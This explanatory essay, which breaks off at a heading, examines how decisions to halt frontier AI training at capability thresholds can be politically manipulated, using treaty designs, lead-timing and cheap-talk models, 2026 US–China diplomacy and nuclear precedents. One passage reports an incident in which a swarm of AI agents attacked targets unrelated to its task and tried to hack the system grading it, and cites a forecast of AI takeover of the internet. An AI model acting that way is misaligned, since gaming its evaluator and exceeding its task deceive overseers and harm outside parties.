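# How decisions to halt AI training at a capability threshold can be politically manipulated

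## How a capability-triggered halt works and where judgement enters

A capability-triggered halt is an agreement to stop training the most advanced AI systems once a model has a specified dangerous ability. No such international agreement is in force, though researchers have drafted several. Some AI companies have made looser voluntary promises, which they keep revising. Under any of these schemes, someone must decide whether a model has the ability. The states and firms that build AI gain or lose by that decision, so they have reasons to manipulate it.

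To train an AI model, a developer runs data through specialised chips in an automated process that adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and no engineer writes its abilities in by hand. Frontier training uses thousands of chips and aims to produce models at least as capable as the best existing ones. The amount of computation used, or compute, is fairly easy to count, but the resulting model's abilities are harder to determine. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, although *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites researchers who warn that this is only an observed pattern and could mislead regulators who rely on it. Developers therefore find out what a model can do largely by testing it.

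A capability threshold is a written description of an ability that the parties agree to treat as dangerous, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Unlike a compute limit, which restricts the computing power used in training, it applies to what the resulting model can do.

### If-then commitments

The usual reason for waiting for evidence of dangerous abilities before restricting AI is that people who disagree about how soon those abilities will appear can still agree to the same conditional commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea of such commitments in 2023, made this argument in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Someone who thinks the abilities are far off will not agree to burdensome restrictions now, but may well agree to restrictions that apply only if the abilities appear, since they expect the commitment to require little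 beyond some testing until then. Someone who thinks the abilities are imminent expects the same commitment to bring real protection soon.

Karnofsky calls such a text an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. Capability X is the tripwire. In the primer's main example, it is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer with such a model may release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that cannot store the model this securely should not keep it at all. Halting training is the fallback, because a developer that sees warning signs and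 keeps training may end up with a model it has promised not to have.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for amateurs and one for state programmes with moderate resources. The others are much cheaper mass persuasion, stronger state cyber operations, faster discovery or exploitation of software flaws, and the automation or acceleration of AI research itself. To qualify, a tripwire should involve a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. These descriptions are careful, but they depend heavily on words like "substantial" and "dramatically", the second of which appears in four of the six tripwires. Two honest experts could read the same results and disagree about whether an acceleration was dramatic.

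Karnofsky's remedy is to pair each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could practically run within a year or so. A model might pass this test and still be unable to do the dangerous task in the real world. But no practical way to check would remain, so Karnofsky argues that one should assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it. This rule is sensible, but it means that a halt can be triggered by an agreed presumption of danger, which a party that dislikes the result can always attack as unproven.

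### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would bring the conditional approach into international law. It would give the main decisions to AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test advanced models. The institutes would set a compute threshold and revise it over time. Crossing the threshold would only lead the institutes or other public bodies to examine the model at intervals during its development, with some access to its inner workings. If the institutes determined that the model posed an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to make sure that its development paused. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective.

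The proposal gives no clear instruction to an institute that is unsure whether a model's risk is acceptable, and given the state of testing, many would be unsure. The institutes should be convinced that the risk is acceptable, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But training pauses only when they determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. A developer would naturally argue that training can continue until the institutes make that determination, while a rival state would argue that it must stop until they are convinced the risk is acceptable.

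The institutes are also national bodies. Some tests need deep access to a model and a security clearance, and Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run those only on models from its own jurisdiction. American and Chinese officials would therefore each judge their own country's models, and each side would have to trust the other's results. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, in early 2025, China had no official national institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

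### A fixed limit instead

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states act before a dangerous model appears by banning all training runs above a fixed amount of compute (10²⁴ operations), whatever the resulting model could do. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of AI far smarter than humans until someone knows how to do it safely. They argue that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and that setting the limit too high would do enormous harm. They also think delay could make a halt harder to verify, because chips may spread and AI may begin to speed up its own development.

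This leaves much less to argue about. Inspectors would have to work out which chips ran, for how long and on what. These questions are difficult, but they have factual answers. Nobody would have to decide whether a model was "substantially" helpful to a terrorist.

The draft still requires some judgement. As algorithms and data improve, models of a given training size become more capable, so a limit that is safe one year may be too loose a few years later, and somebody has to decide when to lower it. The draft gives control of the agreement to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. States would also ban research that advances toward superintelligence, and somebody would have to decide which research that covers. The limit on training size is simple, but it would stop many harmless models along with any dangerous ones. Scher and colleagues accept that their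 plan gives up useful AI and the American lead, and that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it.

### The decision in six steps

It helps to take a capability-triggered halt apart. Whatever the design, the decision passes through roughly these steps:

1. Define the threshold. The parties write the trigger, the condition that starts the halt. A party can push for wording that its rival's models will meet before its own do.
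2. Declare models. Each developer or state gives the assessor, the body that examines the evidence, a declaration of its models and training runs. It can leave out an awkward run or describe it as something that falls outside the agreement.
3. Test them. Evaluators try to bring out the most that each model can do, an effort known as elicitation. A developer that wants a low score can give the testers poor tools and too little time.
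4. Assess the results. The assessor works out what the scores mean for the real world. A state can fill the panel with experts who depend on it or on its companies.
5. Vote on a finding. Members turn the assessment into a determination, the official finding that a model has or has not met the trigger. A member can stall the vote, veto it or sell its support for a concession on something else.
6. Apply the consequence. States stop the training that the agreement covers. A government can enforce the halt slowly at home while demanding that its rival obey at once.

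Mistakes and manipulation at one step on this list affect the later ones. An undeclared model goes untested, and even the best panel cannot identify an ability that weak testing failed to bring out. The designs also put different people in charge. Under a purely voluntary if-then commitment, the developer can carry out every step itself. The treaty gives most of the work to the institutes but leaves the last step to governments. Scher and colleagues' draft almost entirely removes the testing of individual models, so politics enters mainly through setting the limit and finding the chips.

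Steps three and four are hard even for people with no stake in the outcome. Karnofsky points out that a model can look harmless in a test and then show the dangerous ability with different prompts, further training or better tools. It can also look dangerous because it has memorised similar problems. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science, and quote the UK's institute as saying that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

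It is also unclear what a high score proves. Scholefield and colleagues summarise Luca Righetti's argument that a model that does badly on a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer biology questions may still be unable to help an amateur build a weapon. Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could do such work with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to provide positive evidence of safety, although they admit that developers cannot yet fully explain how their systems reach conclusions. Where the burden of proof falls matters a great deal for manipulation, because a developer gains from confusion if the assessor must prove danger, while its rivals gain from it if the developer must prove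 safety.

### False and missed triggers

The decision can go wrong through either a false trigger, where a halt is ordered although no model has crossed the threshold, or a missed trigger, where a model crosses the threshold and no halt follows.

A false trigger first hurts the developer, which loses time and money, and its home state, which may lose a lead. It also delays useful products for users. A missed trigger could hurt almost anyone, including people in countries that have no advanced AI and no say in the decision, while the developer keeps the revenue until something goes wrong. People hurt by a false trigger know it and can complain immediately, but the people a missed trigger would hurt are scattered and mostly do not know it yet.

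A little arithmetic shows how far this can pull people apart. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, F the cost of a false trigger and M the cost of a missed one. If correct decisions cost nothing, a halt is the better bet when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, that is, when

p > F / (F + M).

Suppose that a missed trigger would cause $100 billion in damage, the larger of Karnofsky's two yardsticks, and that a false one would waste $10 billion. For the world as a whole, a halt makes sense once the probability that the danger is real passes about 9%. A developer that would pay the whole $10 billion but suffer only a tenth of the catastrophe should wait until the probability reaches 50%. A rival that loses nothing from the halt would want one at any probability above zero, and a rival that profits from it would want one even at zero. These made-up numbers illustrate a real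 problem. The parties could agree on every test result and still disagree about the halt, and each would have a motive to present its disagreement as a scientific one.

Since most tests are easier than the real dangerous task, Karnofsky suggests a safety margin, so that the commitment takes effect when a model seems close to the tripwire. If the parties write this margin into the trigger, a halt can be correct under the agreement even though the model could not yet do great harm, and the developer will call it a false trigger anyway.

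### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China, the two states that matter most, have so far only agreed to talk. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI as part of trade talks in September 2026 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September, after weeks of public calls for stricter rules or a slowdown, Xi and Donald Trump agreed to establish a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The White House promised the next meeting by November, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) placed it in November.

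The announced terms include no threshold, no assessor and no duty to stop training, so they don't amount to even the beginnings of a halt. An incident channel is mainly useful after something has gone wrong, whereas a capability-triggered halt depends on a finding made beforehand. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported on 11 November that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models. That plan is the most relevant one, and it would at least help with the third step.

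Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). A day later Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It is unclear whether officials also held the promised session of the AI dialogue. AsiaOne's report doesn't mention one, and Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article published on 24 November, still described the next session as set for that month. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

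## Why a leading state may want an early trigger

If every state stops frontier training on the same day, the state or firm with the most capable AI keeps its lead for as long as the halt lasts. The date therefore matters to both the leader and the follower, however dangerous the models are. A party that gains from an early halt has a reason to read ambiguous test results as a crossed threshold, while one that gains from a late halt has a reason to call them inconclusive.

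### What the date is worth

Suppose the leader is six months ahead, so that the follower's best model matches what the leader had half a year ago, and suppose the follower gains one month per quarter. A halt today preserves a lead of six months. A halt in a year preserves only two, and a halt in eighteen months preserves nothing. If the lead today is L months and the follower closes r months of it each month, a halt after t months preserves

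L − rt.

In this example, the leader is six months ahead (L = 6) and loses a third of a month of its lead for each month it waits (r = 1/3), so it should want the halt now. The follower should want to wait, preferably until it has overtaken the leader and a halt would preserve its own lead.

If the gap is widening instead, the leader has a reason to delay the halt, because a leader that gains one month per quarter will be ten months ahead in a year. The follower has a reason to ask for a halt immediately.

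| Trend of the gap | Lead after a halt today | Lead after a halt in a year | Who gains from halting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower gains 1 month per quarter | 6 months | 2 months | Leader |
| No change | 6 months | 6 months | Neither |
| Leader gains 1 month per quarter | 6 months | 10 months | Follower |

Predicting when each party will want a halt therefore requires knowing how it expects the gap to change, as well as who leads. The parties may expect different things. If both expect to gain ground soon, both will want to wait, and neither will ask for a halt. If both fear losing ground, both will want a halt immediately, and that is probably the best time to negotiate.

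The shared danger gives even a follower that gains by waiting a reason to want an early halt. Suppose that each month of waiting improves the follower's position by an amount worth $10 billion, and that a catastrophe would cost it $1 trillion. It should still want an immediate halt if each further month of training adds more than one percentage point to the probability of catastrophe. These numbers are invented, but they show why the parties would end up arguing about the monthly risk, since the follower has a motive to put it below one point and the leader has a motive to put it above.

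A halt also preserves the ranking only if the follower has to stop too. If an agreement bans only models above the threshold, the follower can keep training until it reaches the threshold and catches up. A leader will therefore want a halt that stops every state at its current capability level, while a follower will want one that lets every state train up to the same limit. The leader can reasonably argue that its version is safer, and the follower that its own is fairer.

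It is not even clear whether the gap between the United States and China is growing or shrinking. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead and that existing trends continue. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is compute rather than a few months of research. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI improves, because it can then run more AI researchers and experiments at once. Parrack also addresses the objections that export controls might fail and that China might pool its computing power when the United States could not.

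If Parrack is right, the gap should tend to widen, and a purely selfish American government would want to wait. But an official in that government with the same selfish aim would want to stop early if they expected smuggled chips and copied models to help China catch up.

### The clock that runs during a halt

A leading state's advantage may protect it much less a year into a halt than at the start, even if the lead looks the same. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model to work out how much time each country would have to respond if the other secretly resumed training.

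In Gan's main example the follower is six months behind. If the leader stopped alone, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, because it makes about four fifths of its initial progress by picking up methods that the leader has already developed, a process Gan calls diffusion. As the gap closes there is less to pick up, and the follower has to rely on its own slower research. In the simplest version of the model, the catch-up time is

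T = ln(1 + u) / δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. With a u of about 3.9, the catch-up time is twice the original lead. With no diffusion at all, the two are equal.

If both countries pause, their models stay as they were, but each country keeps installing chips. In the example, each country's total compute doubles every six months, so the later a follower secretly resumed training, the faster it would catch up. It would need 12 months if it started on the first day of the pause, 8.61 months if it started after a year and 5.74 months if it started after two. The visible gap between the models would be the same in each case.

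Inspection has to make up for the lost time. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 from mutual restraint, 1.0 from an open race and 3.2 from a secret advance that the other fails to answer. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both end up in the open race. With p as the probability of a timely catch, cheating stops paying when

1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) ≤ 2.5,

or when p is at least about 32%. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep p that high, and this costs more. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. In the example, the cost reaches that limit in month 18.9 of the pause, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could hold through month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin.

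Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so month 18.9 isn't a forecast for any real treaty. A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unattractive, but a country that cheated anyway would escape detection about two times in three. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader but still reaches the most advanced AI after the leader does, because the leader restarts after three years and moves faster. The timing matters most if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

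A leader whose advantage is shrinking has an honest reason to want an early trigger, because a later halt would be harder to police. A follower with as much compute as the leader, though still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But a lopsided contest also makes an agreement fragile. If the leader expects to win 55% of the control at stake in an open race, rather than half, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the last date on which the agreement can hold moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

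### Who gains from keeping the halt in place

A halt is worth more to the leading state the longer it preserves that state's lead, so the parties will also fight over when the halt should end. Finke surveyed earlier treaties on arms and the environment and found none with criteria for ending the whole agreement. Their exit clauses mostly deal with a single state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

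Finke looks for "relaxation conditions", which specify when the parties may raise the limit on training. A good condition should track the real risk even when interested parties try to manipulate it. Companies would work hard to satisfy the condition regardless of its intent, and Finke warns that some actor might also spend resources on keeping the limits after AI has become safe to develop. A leading state that wants to preserve its lead would have an obvious motive to do so.

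None of the options removes this problem. A fixed time limit is easy to verify, but developers can prepare for the day it expires, and everyone knows when to lobby for or against renewal. A council of experts could judge whether the risk has fallen, but governments may weigh the risks differently and resent losing control. A right to withdraw protects sovereignty, but it also partly protects the leading members' position. Finke sets the notice period at four months by considering a state outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to draw level with the leading members, who would then need time to stay ahead of it.

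Finke recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation, founded at the start, would specify the conditions for safe development. States could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Leaving the conditions until later is sensible because so little is known about what safe development will require. But the follower would have to accept second place now, before anyone has written the exit terms.

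### The slowdown proposals of 2026

These motives became a public issue in 2026, largely because of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In a May policy paper, Anthropic wrote that if the United States and its allies stopped others from evading export controls and copying their models, they might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". The company called such a lead enormously advantageous and thought it would also help efforts to work with Chinese experts on safety.

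A month later Anthropic published a report on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The report's main condition for a meaningful slowdown or pause, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, was that several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop "under the same conditions" and be able to verify that the others had stopped. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai accurately described this as a conditional, collective pause that would need both the United States and China, and treated the report as part of Anthropic's long-term positioning. In July, according to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

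Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system grading it. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

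The plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei added that pacing does not mean halting training. The proposal is therefore much weaker than a capability-triggered halt, but it raises the same question about who benefits.

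Amodei's essay was contentious because of its treatment of China. He wrote that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that the essay also urged the US government to keep advanced AI chips and the machines that make them out of China, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. Democracies could slow down only as far as the American lead allowed, since Amodei feared that Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. American companies would use part of their lead to work on safety while the government tried to stop China from closing the gap. China would be asked to cooperate in the plan's last step.

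Gan's model offers some support for this combination. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for restrictions on hardware, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Halving diffusion, which stands in for better protection of methods, lengthens it to 14.9. It also suggests that a leader whose follower relies heavily on diffusion could slow down by more than its lead in months, so Amodei's limit may be too strict.

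The other large American labs quickly backed the essay, as Berkowitz (2026) describes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, though he had stayed out of earlier industry appeals for a slowdown. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 that afternoon. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the direction that evening but said the details needed work.

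This support is only weak evidence of good faith. A slowdown that locked in Anthropic's position would seem to hurt its rivals, so their agreement counts against the simplest version of the charge. But a rival that expected to fall further behind would also want the leader to slow down, as the timing model predicts. Berkowitz suggests that they all also wanted to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others, and that endorsing restraint may have been the industry's only way to do so while members of Congress were demanding action.

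### Replies from Washington and Beijing

David Sacks, a former Trump official who is influential in Silicon Valley, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own before any government made them. If they did not, he wrote in a post that Berkowitz quotes, everyone would know that their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. According to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said the companies were responsible for making AI safe.

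President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, Associated Press). If Trump had only wanted to freeze the American lead, he might have welcomed Amodei's plan. His answer makes more sense if he expected the lead to grow, or thought that Americans would slow down and China would not.

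Chinese officials objected more to the terms of a slowdown than to slowing down itself. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance, and called on all parties to work together. The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan, who took the remark from the state-run Global Times.

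The Global Times interviewed Chinese researchers who made the argument in more detail. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei admitted China's cooperation was needed while advocating restrictions to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on AI for robots at an institute in Shenzhen, thought that saying AI will settle the future of civilisation turns a company like Anthropic from an ordinary business into "strategic infrastructure".

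Xiang's point is the strongest of these because it concerns the terms of the plan and holds whatever Amodei's motives were. The point about competition is true, but it applies equally to China, whose developers compete with Anthropic and whose government would gain from access to better chips.

Amodei kept the same combination in the November follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first, and argued that the United States should pursue coordination with China while keeping export controls firm. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

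### Does the capture story fit?

Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, often by imposing rules that burden newcomers more than incumbents. Alex Tabarrok, an economist who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Tyler Cowen, argued in September that this pattern does not fit the calls for a slowdown. Cowen (2026) agreed in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*. If regulatory capture were the motive, a pause would be an odd thing for an incumbent to want, because it would stop frontier companies from doing what they do best while smaller companies well behind the frontier could carry on.

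This is a good reply to the claim that companies want a pause to keep out start-ups, but a weaker one to the timing argument. A paused leader can keep selling the best model on the market, save much of the cost of building the next one and stop worrying about the rival a few months behind. Whether that is better for the leader than racing depends, again, on how it expects its lead to change.

Cowen argues instead that Amodei, Altman and Musk each sincerely believe the world would be better off if their own company won the race, because they don't trust the others with very powerful AI. He thinks people should believe them when they say they are acting altruistically, even though their selfish motives point the same way. This seems right, and such sincerity makes manipulation harder to spot. A chief executive who honestly thinks the company's lead protects the world may slant the evidence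 for a threshold without feeling dishonest.

Other critics think the companies have too much influence over the rules, even if the companies mean well. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big business doesn't need to capture regulations it created. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race to the bottom makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

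The timing model also gives a reason to doubt that Amodei was only protecting a lead. If AI had begun to improve itself, the company with the best AI might well have expected to pull further ahead, and a selfish leader should then want to delay a halt. But Anthropic had complained in May that copying and smuggling were keeping China close behind, which would be a reason to want a halt sooner. A leader can sincerely hold both beliefs.

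Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) raises a more practical objection to freezing a ranking: China will not sign a deal that makes it permanently second. It concludes that the United States must be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual agreement. Such pressure may well make refusing less attractive, but it does little to make second place acceptable. A follower that signs under pressure has more reason to cheat or leave when its position improves.

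### Nuclear agreements as freezes of a ranking

Governments faced this problem in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for controlling atomic energy to the United Nations. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. Under the plan, an international authority would own or control all dangerous atomic activity, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union would have had to accept inspectors and abandon its own project while the Americans still had their weapons. American scientists would have known how to build more even after the United States gave up its bombs.

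Soviet diplomats proposed banning and destroying the existing bombs first and leaving most of the controls for later. Each government preferred the order that suited it and could defend that order on principle. They never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests involved two powers that were much more evenly matched. The Soviet Union finished a test series in March and then announced a halt, just before a large American series was due to begin. The United States and Britain completed their own tests before stopping at the end of October, and the Soviet Union carried out two more in early November. Each government wanted the freeze to start right after its own tests. That spring, President Eisenhower's science advisers had judged that a halt would preserve a technical advantage that the United States would otherwise lose, which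 is almost exactly how a leading state with a shrinking lead would reason.

The nuclear testing moratorium had no inspectors. It held until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and conducted dozens of tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. Western instruments could detect the explosions but gave little warning of the preparations. Gan's model describes a similar danger, in which a country becomes able to break out of the agreement faster while the visible ranking stays the same.

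The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the most explicit example of an agreement that froze a ranking of states. Any state that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counted as a nuclear-weapon state, and every other member had to renounce nuclear weapons. In return, they got help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament in good faith. Most countries signed. India refused, calling the treaty discriminatory, and tested a device in 1974. The treaty was originally set to last 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, although the nuclear powers had not disarmed. A state that is behind in AI today could reasonably worry that a temporary halt to training would also become permanent.

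The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that many states will accept an unequal deal if they get something in return and fear the alternative. But most of its members were not close to building a bomb. China today is more like the Soviet Union in 1946, a capable rival that expects to catch up, so the failure of the Baruch Plan is the more relevant precedent.

### Testing good faith

A leader can want an early trigger for selfish reasons and still be right that a model is dangerous. Critics should check which parts of its case rest on its own word. The OpenAI incident happened at one of Anthropic's rivals, and METR, an independent evaluator, investigated it. The forecast that a swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months is Amodei's own judgement. Critics can doubt the forecast without dismissing the incident, and the fact that Anthropic was ahead doesn't settle whether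 to believe either one.

Motives matter more when someone has to judge a claim that nobody can check, or decide whether to trust the party making it. The most useful test of a leader's motives is whether it would itself accept the rule it proposes for others, with the same threshold, inspections and duty to stop, including for models it has not released. Anthropic's June condition, that labs in several countries stop on the same terms, passes this test as written. The September plan does not clearly pass it, because the chip controls would apply to only one side.

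Defenders of the controls can say they are insurance against a rival whose compliance nobody can verify. If that is their purpose, the United States should be willing to relax at least some of them once inspectors can reliably confirm that China has stopped training. If no amount of verification would be enough, the aim is to stay ahead of China. There may be military reasons for that aim, but then American officials should not present the controls as part of a neutral safety agreement.

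Asking a party to commit to a rule before it knows whether the gap will grow or shrink would also help. A leader that supports a threshold only while its lead is shrinking is probably trying to protect that lead. Sacks's dare to slow down first and alone is a poor test, because a company can believe that everyone should slow down and still expect that doing so alone would achieve little except handing the market to a less careful rival. A smaller sacrifice is more informative, such as letting in outside evaluators who can report things the company would prefer to hide. Anthropic made that commitment without waiting for its competitors.

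The motives of trailing states need testing too. A government that calls every proposed halt a plot to hold it back should be able to say what halt it would accept, and on what date. If it will stop only after it has caught up, it is timing the halt for its own advantage, just as the leader would be. Offering equal terms can also be a tactic, if the side making the offer knows the other must refuse. The Soviet proposal of 1946 sounded fair because it would have left both countries without bombs, but the United States would have had to disarm before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

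## What an assessor can learn from parties with a stake

An assessor can learn something even from a party that plainly wants a particular answer, but how much depends on how far that party's interests differ from its own. Economists have studied this in detail for cheap talk, meaning claims that a party can make at no loss to itself and that nobody can check. A halt would produce many such claims, because only a developer knows how hard its own testers tried, and a state that accuses a rival will rarely reveal its intelligence sources. If the assessor can check the evidence, a party can withhold it but cannot lie about it, a distinction Kartik draws in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*.

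### Why only coarse claims are credible

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of cheap talk, in which a sender knows the facts and a receiver has to act on them. Here the sender is a state that knows how dangerous an AI model is, and the receiver is the assessor. Danger is a number θ between 0 and 1, and the assessor at first thinks every value equally likely. The state makes a claim, and the assessor then chooses a response *a*, from 0 for no restrictions to 1 for a complete halt.

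The assessor wants its response to match the danger. The sender wants the response to be higher than that by a fixed amount b, its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the response and the one it wanted:

assessor's loss = (a − θ)²

sender's loss = (a − θ − b)²

A positive b fits a rival that wants a harsher response than the danger justifies, and a negative b fits a developer state that wants a milder one. The assessor knows b but cannot commit in advance to how it will react to a claim.

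Suppose that b is 0.05 and that the assessor takes every claim at face value. A rival that knows the danger is 0.50 will claim 0.55 and get exactly the response it wants. If the assessor works this out and subtracts 0.05, the rival will claim 0.60. The rival can offset any such correction, so exact claims can't be credible. A claim stays credible only if it covers a range so wide that claiming the next range up would produce a stronger response than the rival wants.

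The widths of these ranges follow from one condition. Suppose that the sender's possible claims divide the scale into intervals at the cut points θ₁, θ₂ and so on. When the assessor hears that the danger lies in some interval, its best response is the midpoint. Now take a sender whose true danger sits exactly on the cut point θₙ. It must be indifferent between the responses on either side. If it preferred the higher one, senders just below the cut point would also claim the higher interval, and the claim would no longer mean what the assessor thought. Its ideal response, θₙ + b, therefore has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4: Cheap Talk*, reduces this to

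θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b.

Each interval is wider than the one below it by 4b. When b is 0.05, the difference is 0.2. If the lowest of three intervals has width w, then w + (w + 0.2) + (w + 0.4) = 1, so w is 0.133 and the cut points are 0.133 and 0.467. A fourth interval would not fit, because the extra widths alone would total 1.2. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, works through the algebra for any number of intervals.

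The rival can therefore say the equivalent of "low", "medium" or "high", and the assessor responds with about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. A rival at the upper cut point of 0.467 would like a response of 0.517, which is about 0.217 away from both 0.30 and 0.73, so it gains nothing by switching between "medium" and "high".

The assessor can learn a lot from three vague words. Its average loss equals the variance in θ that remains after it hears the claim, which is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if it hears nothing. The number of usable words falls quickly as the bias grows. At a bias of 0.25, even two intervals would need widths of 0 and 1, so the sender can convey nothing.

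| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Remaining variance | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 | 0% |

The intervals also differ in width, which is useful to an assessor. For a developer state with an equal bias in the opposite direction, the cut points are 0.533 and 0.867. Its most reassuring claim covers more than half the scale, while its gravest admission means the danger is in the top 13%. In *Cheap Talk*, a lecture on corporate disclosure, Smith observes that firms can likewise report bad results more precisely than good ones. An assessor should treat a developer's admissions as fairly exact and its reassurances as vague.

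All this assumes that danger can take any value. If a model could only sit at 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, a rival with a bias of 0.05 would tell the truth, since the smallest possible lie would overshoot the outcome it wants by 0.2. In Wolitzky's version of this example, the bias is 3/16 and a sender at 0 does better by lying, because claiming 0.25 misses its ideal by only 1/16, while the truth misses by 3/16. A treaty that sorted models into a few danger levels would not have the same effect as truly discrete values, because the models would still vary continuously and some would always sit just below a line.

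### The sender loses too

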